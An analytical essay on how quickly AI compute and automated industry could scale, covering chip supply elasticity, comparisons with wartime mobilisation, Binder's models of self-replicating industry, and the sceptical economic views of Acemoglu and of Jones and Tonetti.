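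### When prices respond

A government that wanted more chips than the companies were already buying would have to pay suppliers to make them. How many it got would depend on the supply elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when the price rises by one percent. Call it *e*, and measure everything as a multiple of what it would have been without the extra spending:

quantity = price^e

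spending = price × quantity

Substituting the first line into the second gives:

quantity = spending^(e/(1+e))

With *e* at 0.5, the exponent is one-third. Ten times the spending then buys 2.2 times as many chips, each at 4.6 times the price. The table gives results for other values of *e*.

| Supply elasticity (*e*) | Chips bought with twice the spending | Chips bought with ten times the spending | Price at ten times the spending |
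|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | ×1.1 | ×1.5 | ×6.8 |
| 0.5 | ×1.3 | ×2.2 | ×4.6 |
| 1 | ×1.4 | ×3.2 | ×3.2 |
| 2 | ×1.6 | ×4.6 | ×2.2 |
| 5 | ×1.8 | ×6.8 | ×1.5 |

These elasticities are illustrations, but the limits on chip factories suggest which are realistic. With top priority, AI chip output could rise at most 1.9-fold in a year, but it was already on course to rise about 1.6-fold, so priority would add at most a fifth. If doubling the budget were enough to get all of that extra output, *e* would be about 0.3. Over three years, a national push could add at most half to expected output, which implies an *e* of about 1.4 on the same assumption.

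So 0.5 is slightly generous for one year, and 2 is plausible for five years, which would give ASML and its suppliers time to build new plants. The formula is too optimistic about very large, sudden increases in spending. Factories could not supply 2.2 times as many chips within a year at any price, so most of a tenfold budget would go toward higher prices.

Prices in 2026 show this on a smaller scale. The cost of renting an H100 rose 40 percent during a surge in demand, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, although the chip was several years old. Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on compute and infrastructure fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to $1.72 in the third. The research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed the drop mainly on buying $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices. That was about half of its compute and infrastructure spending that quarter.

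A government could avoid paying this much by fixing prices and allocating the chips itself, as the War Production Board allocated steel. The government would save money but would not get more chips that year. Fixing prices would also weaken the incentive to build factories, unless the government paid for them directly.

A new chip also takes about four months to make and another three to six months to get running in a data centre. If a government doubled spending in January, with *e* at 0.5, orders would rise by 26 percent, but the extra chips would not be running until the autumn. If chips bought during a year normally make up two-thirds of those in place at its end, as in 2025, the country would finish the year with about 4 percent more compute than it otherwise would have.

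Large buyers therefore order far ahead. Forlini reports that Anthropic has committed $417 billion to computing that starts in 2026 and 2027, and another $125–150 billion to computing that starts between 2028 and 2031.

### Doubling every year

The leading developers can increase their compute faster than the industry as a whole as long as they can take chips from others. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to a yearly rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Once the leaders use most of the world's chips, quadrupling their compute every year would require total AI capital expenditure to more than double every year, according to Epoch AI.

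Spending that starts at 2 percent of GDP and doubles every year reaches 40 percent after 4.3 years. The table compares that path with US military spending as a share of GDP from 1939 onward.

| Year | AI share, doubling yearly | US military share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1% (1939) |
| 1 | 4% | 2% (1940) |
| 2 | 8% | 11% (1941) |
| 3 | 16% | 31% (1942) |
| 4 | 32% | 42% (1943) |

The AI path would take about as long as the American military buildup of the 1940s, so a government has moved money this fast before, though only in a world war. The AI share would rise most in the fourth year, by 16 percentage points. The American military share rose most in 1942, by 20 points, and stopped rising after 1943.

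Chip production could not keep up with spending on this path. Over three years, spending would rise eightfold, while AI chip output might rise 4.5- to 6-fold if it had top priority. If all the money went on chips, each would cost 1.3 to 1.8 times as much as it does now. In the fourth year, spending would double again, to about $10 trillion. By then AI would already be using half of the world's advanced wafers, and the number of machines that print them would be growing by about a quarter a year. If chip output also grew by a quarter that year, chip prices would reach 2.1 to 2.9 times today's.

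Dean expects better designs to raise the computing power of a given area of silicon about 1.35-fold a year, or 3.3-fold in four years. Allowing for the increase in costs, a dollar would then buy 1.2 to 1.6 times as much computing as it does today, compared with nearly three times as much if past price trends continued. The supply of electricity would probably slow the build-up further before the fourth year.

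More than half of the chip bill in that fourth year would pay for the price increase. Much of that extra money would become profit for chipmakers and their suppliers, so AI spending could approach a third of GDP while far less than a third of the country's labour and materials had moved to AI.

### What more computing is worth

Capability rises much more slowly than compute. For example, if each tenfold increase in training compute cut a model's prediction errors by a tenth, the first increase would reduce errors from 100 to 90 and the second from 90 to 81, but the second would require ten times as much additional compute as the first. Progress in AI has felt steady mainly because compute has been multiplying every year.

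The Open Philanthropy takeoff model's best guess is that a full takeoff requires 10,000 times more effective compute, or four tenfold increases, each covering a quarter of the distance. Any extra compute can be converted into the time it saves using the model's faster growth rate of fivefold a year.

| Change | Compute | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the spending, *e* = 0.5 | ×1.3 | 7 weeks |
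| Ten times the spending, *e* = 0.5 | ×2.2 | 6 months |
| Pooling rival companies' chips | ×4.5 | 11 months |
| Ten times the spending, *e* = 2 | ×4.6 | 11 months |

Pooling would save about as much time as a tenfold increase in spending sustained for several years, at a tiny fraction of the cost. A country could do both. At the model's slower rate of 2.5-fold a year, each would save about 1.8 times as much time as at the faster rate.

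These figures assume that researchers can make full use of the extra chips. If research results depended equally on compute and on researchers' work, doubling compute with the same staff would raise results by only about 41 percent. Pooling companies' chips has an advantage over making new ones, because it would also bring together their researchers, who could stop repeating one another's experiments. Making new chips doesn't add researchers, and people who can design experiments on the largest models take years to train.

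Researchers also often need the result of one experiment to decide what to try next, so some experiments can't run at the same time. A model might need twelve months of work: five months of experiments that must run in sequence, four months of experiments that could run side by side, and a three-month final training run. With ten times as many chips, the side-by-side experiments would take less than two weeks. If the developer used the extra chips to make the final run larger instead of shorter, the project would still take more than eight months.

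A sudden jump in scale makes this worse. Engineers normally do trial runs at intermediate sizes, because problems that are invisible at one scale can ruin a larger run. Berg and Ho suggest that such work may partly explain why GPT-4.5 took OpenAI longer and far more effort than it expected, although the model used at most about twenty times as much compute as GPT-4. Berg and Ho's project would have had to make a 500-fold jump in two and a half years. At the recent pace of fourfold growth a year, developers would have had four and a half years to find and fix the problems.

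## Would machines that replace labour speed up the change?

Every build-up described so far depended on people. Even the expanded American shipyards of 1943 ran short of workers. If AI and robots could do the work, factories could make their own workforce, but someone would first have to build the robots, the factories to make them and the power plants to run them.

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has made the most detailed attempt to work out how long that would take. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, assumes that AI can already do all the work people do and estimates how fast industry could then copy itself. Binder does not estimate when full automation will arrive.

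### How fast industry could copy itself

The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Binder combined the tables for 398 industries with data on how much equipment each one uses and how fast it wears out. He calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested their entire output. For example, if machines worth $100 produce $70 of new machines a year after paying for their inputs, and $10 of the old ones wear out, the stock grows at a rate of 0.6 a year and doubles in about 14 months.

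Binder starts with free labour and factories running day and night, and adds one cost at a time.

| What the calculation adds | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Paying for robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.59 | 14 months |
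| People consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Replacing the workers costs little. A $30,000 robot that does $30 worth of work an hour, around the clock, earns back its price in six weeks. If robots cost ten times as much and each worker's replacement needed ten times as much computing, the rate in the second row would fall from 0.79 to 0.46, and the economy would then take a year and a half to double.

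Computing is the less certain of the two costs. Binder assumes that matching a human brain takes about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and gives a plausible range spanning four orders of magnitude. People work only about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, and chips can run for all of them, so around 18 million H100s could do the work of 160 million Americans. Chipmakers had sold slightly more than that worldwide by the end of 2025. At the top of the range, the same work would take 1.8 billion H100s, and chip production would limit the speed of everything else.

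### From a small start

Today's economy contains almost no automated industry, so investors would have to start it. Suppose they put a share *s* of GDP (*Y*) into an automated sector each year. The sector reinvests everything it makes and grows by itself at a rate *g*, so its capital *K* changes by:

dK/dt = gK + sY

If the sector starts with nothing, after *t* years it has:

K = (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

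Suppose a dollar of yearly output takes *c* dollars of capital. The new sector then matches the old economy, and total output has doubled, when K = cY. Solving for the time gives:

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + g·c/s)

The United States has roughly three dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, so *c* is 3. With *g* at 0.6, the formula gives these times.

| Share of GDP invested | For comparison | Years until output doubles |
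|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | a tiny private venture | 12.5 |
| 1.4% | US computing infrastructure, early 2026 | 8.1 |
| 13% | all US investment in physical capital | 4.5 |
| 40% | close to the US military share in 1943 | 2.8 |

Spending matters much less here than in a war. A 130-fold cut in investment, from 13 percent to 0.1 percent, would set the sector back about seven doublings. Each doubling takes 14 months, so the delay would be about eight years. Even at 0.1 percent, the sector would catch up with the whole economy in little more than a decade.

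The formula's weakness is that it assumes any dollar can buy the right machines at today's price. An economy that mostly produces services, houses and consumer goods can't suddenly switch 13 percent of its output to machine tools.

### Why electricity comes last

To deal with this, Binder modelled the change across 71 industry groups. An imaginary planner continually decides where to send each industry's output, looking for the quickest route to the mix of industries that grows fastest. No industry can produce more than its installed plant allows, new plant must be made from other industries' output, and consumption can't fall below today's level.

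In that mix, machinery would make up 17 percent of American output, up from about 1 percent now. Primary metals would go from 0.6 to 7 percent, and construction from 5 to 20 percent. Machinery and metals double within months in the model, because they are small and the rest of the economy can easily supply them. Electricity and other utilities are already large, and a power plant ties up a lot of equipment for each dollar of electricity it sells, so the planner has to build a lot of new capacity because it can divert little from other uses. Energy output takes 2.4 years to double even when every plant runs day and night and new plant works as soon as investors pay for it.

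Realistic delays and saving make it slower. In this table the plant still runs day and night.

| Most of GDP that the economy may reinvest | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.8 years | 5.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| No limit | 2.4 years | 4.1 years | 5.6 years |

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, thinks an average delay of three to six months is realistic, and so estimates that electricity would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

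Saving more than about 70 percent of output does not speed up the change further. At that rate, the factories that make machines, steel and power equipment are already working at capacity, and extra savings only compete for the same goods, as extra money for AI chips does now. Scrapping old buildings and equipment for parts hardly helps either, because most of the surplus capital is housing, shops and offices, which people are using and which would be little help in a steelworks. Even if scrapped buildings yielded unrealistically large amounts, the change in the model would be at most a few months faster.

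Machine tools, metals and crowded labour markets held back American war production in turn, and the slowest input also limits the model's economy. But growth in American munitions output slowed sharply after 1942, because a finished tank does not help to make the next one. Growth in the model speeds up, because robots and power plants help to make more of themselves. With no delays, the model's electricity output takes 2.4 years to double the first time, 1.4 the second and 1.1 the third.

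Self-expanding industry also raises the share of output that an economy can redirect. The wartime United States reached a 42 percent military share by cutting what civilians got. Consumption is now about four-fifths of GDP. If output quadruples while consumption stays the same, consumption falls to a fifth of GDP and the other four-fifths can go to expansion. In Binder's model run with flat consumption, the reinvested share passes 60 percent by the second year and approaches 90 percent by the fourth. He doubts that any real country would hold living standards flat for that long.

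The 71 groups are too broad to show some of the shortages that matter most for AI. Gas turbines and ASML's lithography machines both count as machinery, which doubles in months in the model, although buyers wait years for them. Advanced chips share a group with other electronics. The model also starts with a mature robot industry, so it leaves out the years in which companies would learn to run one. Binder points out an error in the other direction, because an economy close to full automation would probably have shifted toward machinery already.

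### Methods built for machines

Binder's first calculations assume 2017 production methods, with machines replacing the people. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows those methods to change and finds that industry could double every four to eight months.

Part of the gain from replacing labour with machines comes from no longer needing offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments, and part comes from returning to older production methods. A steel mill of 1947 needed far more workers than a modern one but less equipment per ton, so it is the better choice when labour costs almost nothing. The top growth rate the American economy could reach with nearly free labour has more than halved since 1947, because companies bought machines to save on wages.

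Another part comes from building cheaper machines that wear out sooner, but the numbers for this part are weakly supported. Binder took the limits for each kind of equipment from the AI model Claude and says they are not based on measurements.

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* deals with cheap electricity. If today's solar panels supplied all the energy, the economy would double in about 17 months, compared with 7 months if it ran on fossil fuels. Panels last twenty-five years, however, and much of their material protects them from the weather. A thin panel built to last one year could generate the energy used to make it, its wiring and its storage in about ten days, and the power system could then double every few weeks. This depends on a kind of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a commercial scale, and on decades' worth of engineering progress. Binder does not show that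 robots and chips could keep up, and thinks their long supply chains might be the tighter limit.

### Directing people before replacing them

AI could raise physical output before robots work well. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a note for the research group Forethought, divide the change into three stages. First, AI directs human workers, watching through phones or body-worn cameras and telling each person what to do next. Robots then take over the work, including making more robots. Eventually very small machines do the building, because they can copy themselves faster than large ones.

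They put the gain from the first stage at roughly tenfold, by multiplying three guesses:

- Ordinary workers come close to the best ones, which doubles output.
- Badly run firms come close to the best-run ones, which triples it.
- Office workers whose jobs AI has taken move to manual work, which doubles it again.

The middle factor is probably much too high. Binder used similar evidence on gaps between plants and attributed only about a third of the gap to things AI could fix, such as poor management. That gives manufacturers about 12 percent more output from the same inputs. With 1.12 in place of 3, the total is about 4.5-fold. Even that would need several times as much steel and electricity, which better instructions can't supply. For comparison, from 1942 the American aircraft industry reorganised under extreme pressure and got about 40 percent more aircraft from each unit of labour and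 floor space.

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that robots would at first double in number about once a year. The latest doubling of the world's robots took six years. They expect the cost of robots to halve, and the growth rate to double as a result, with every one to five doublings. If each halving took three doublings, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the three after that nine months. The number of robots would then grow about 500-fold in a little over five years. The later doublings are much less certain than the first, because the estimate leaves out shortages of materials and construction delays matter more as growth gets faster.

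The third stage rests on an analogy with fruit flies, which have brains and can double their numbers in days. Davidson and Hadshar think machines might be able to double that fast too. This stage has little bearing on how fast a country could redirect its output toward AI in the next decade.

### Robots from car plants

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about the economics of advanced AI, set out much of this argument in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He also expected AI to guide human workers at first, and thought industry could then convert to making robots, as car plants converted to war production in the Second World War.

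Car plants are a plausible source of capacity for building humanoid robots, because a robot contains much the same things as a car, including metal, motors, batteries and electronics. The world makes about 90 million vehicles a year. If a robot took as much factory capacity as a car, converting all the plants would yield 90 million robots a year.

The wartime record suggests that conversion would be slower and less complete than that. American carmakers took over truck and tank production quickly but were slow to master bombers, and robot hands and joints may be similarly hard to master. In a 2025 estimate based on suppliers of humanoid robot parts, Epoch AI found that companies could plausibly be making 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. It also found that well-established kinds of robot had doubled in number every 10 to 16 months.

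In Binder's model, the number of robots passes 20 million in the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. The fourth-year figure is in line with Epoch AI's estimate, provided the robot factories start promptly. Twenty million robots running around the clock could work as many hours as almost 90 million full-time workers. Once robots can do the work, a shortage of them is unlikely to slow the expansion for long, and power and materials would matter more.

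### Reasons to expect less

In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add only about 1 percent to American GDP over a decade. About a fifth of work tasks were exposed to AI, and he assumed that companies could profitably automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. AI would cut the cost of those automated tasks by about 14 percent. Multiplying the two percentages gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7 percent, and the accompanying investment raises the effect on GDP to about 1 percent.

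Binder objects that this assumes AI stays at its 2023 abilities, and notes that researchers at the leading AI companies have since largely stopped writing their own code. The objection is fair, and 4.6 percent already looks low. But Acemoglu and Binder mostly answer different questions. Acemoglu estimates how a limited technology affects an economy that still needs human workers, while Binder estimates what happens once the economy no longer needs them.

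Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti expect machines to take over more and more tasks, but to raise growth only slowly at first. Production needs all its steps, so the ones that improve slowest, the "weak links", hold back the rest. Across American industries, machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people have. Yet if companies had automated nothing new after 1950 and only used better machines for the same tasks, 87 percent of productivity growth since then would not have happened. In their baseline forecast, AI raises output by 4 percent by 2040 and by 19 percent by 2060. Growth eventually explodes, but this takes most of a century.

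Binder replies that automation frees people for the remaining tasks. If one task in twenty still needs humans, all the workers who used to do the other nineteen can move to it, and output can grow twentyfold before labour runs short again. This works when most people can learn the remaining task, but it works badly if that task is tuning a chip factory or aligning the optics in an ASML machine, because a laid-off accountant would need years of training. People may keep doing jobs such as babysitting and singing without slowing the factories.

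Raw materials look like a smaller obstacle. Binder finds that extracting copper, nickel, lead and zinc would take two to three times as much equipment over the economy's first few doublings, but mining is about 1 percent of output, so this barely changes the growth rate. Oil is the exception, since growing the economy fourfold with today's methods would use up most of the remaining supply. Land would run out much later. Covering all of it with solar panels would supply more than 300 times the world's present energy use, though caesium and iodine, two minor elements in the thin panels Binder considers, would run short after a few doublings.

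Testing and commissioning take time that extra labour can't always shorten. Concrete has to harden and furnace linings have to cure. A chip factory needs months of trial production before most of its chips work, and an advanced wafer takes about 90 days to pass through. Binder includes such delays, but his fast case removes all regulatory time and assumes builders match the quickest projects on record. If commissioning and permits kept the average delay at a year, the first doubling of electricity would take five and a half to seven years.

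Governments might also refuse to allow the robots. Binder answers that some other state or country would accept them and soon be far richer. This is persuasive for ordinary factories, which companies can put almost anywhere, but less so for AI chips, which depend on a handful of suppliers in a few countries. A few governments acting together could slow the supply of computing to the robots even if dozens of others welcomed them. Local refusals can also delay construction, as the votes against data centres in November showed.

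Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), both then at Epoch AI, weighed nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules out growth about ten times faster than today's, which leaves open how likely such growth is. Vasco Grilo, reposting Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), similarly argues that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely one is. The Foundation for American Innovation's sceptical *The Limits to Explosive Growth* accepts that an intelligence explosion is coming, but forecasts growth far below what the models imply.

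### What evidence could settle

Economists could already measure some of these disputed quantities, such as labour's share of the cost of AI chips, data centres and power, counting the wages paid by suppliers and their suppliers. Automation would make AI hardware much cheaper if that share is high, but would help less at first if most of the price is profit and machinery. *Explosive growth from substitution*, an essay that takes the Industrial Revolution as a test case, calls this share its most uncertain variable and says nobody has yet studied it seriously.

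Factories could measure the gain from AI direction within a year or so by giving AI guidance to some randomly chosen production lines and not to others. A gain near 10 percent would support Binder's figure, and one near threefold would support Davidson and Hadshar's. Robot prices and sales will show whether production is doubling every year, and data on how much computing AI agents use on ordinary jobs will narrow the estimate of how many chips it takes to replace a worker.

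The dispute over the last few tasks is harder to settle, because nobody can list them until machines have taken over the others. Chip manufacturing is the industry to watch. If AI and robots shorten the time it takes to build a lithography machine or bring a chip factory up to full output, they will ease the bottleneck that now limits AI. If they only make warehouses and car plants cheaper to run, the economy could automate a great deal of work and still wait years for more computing.
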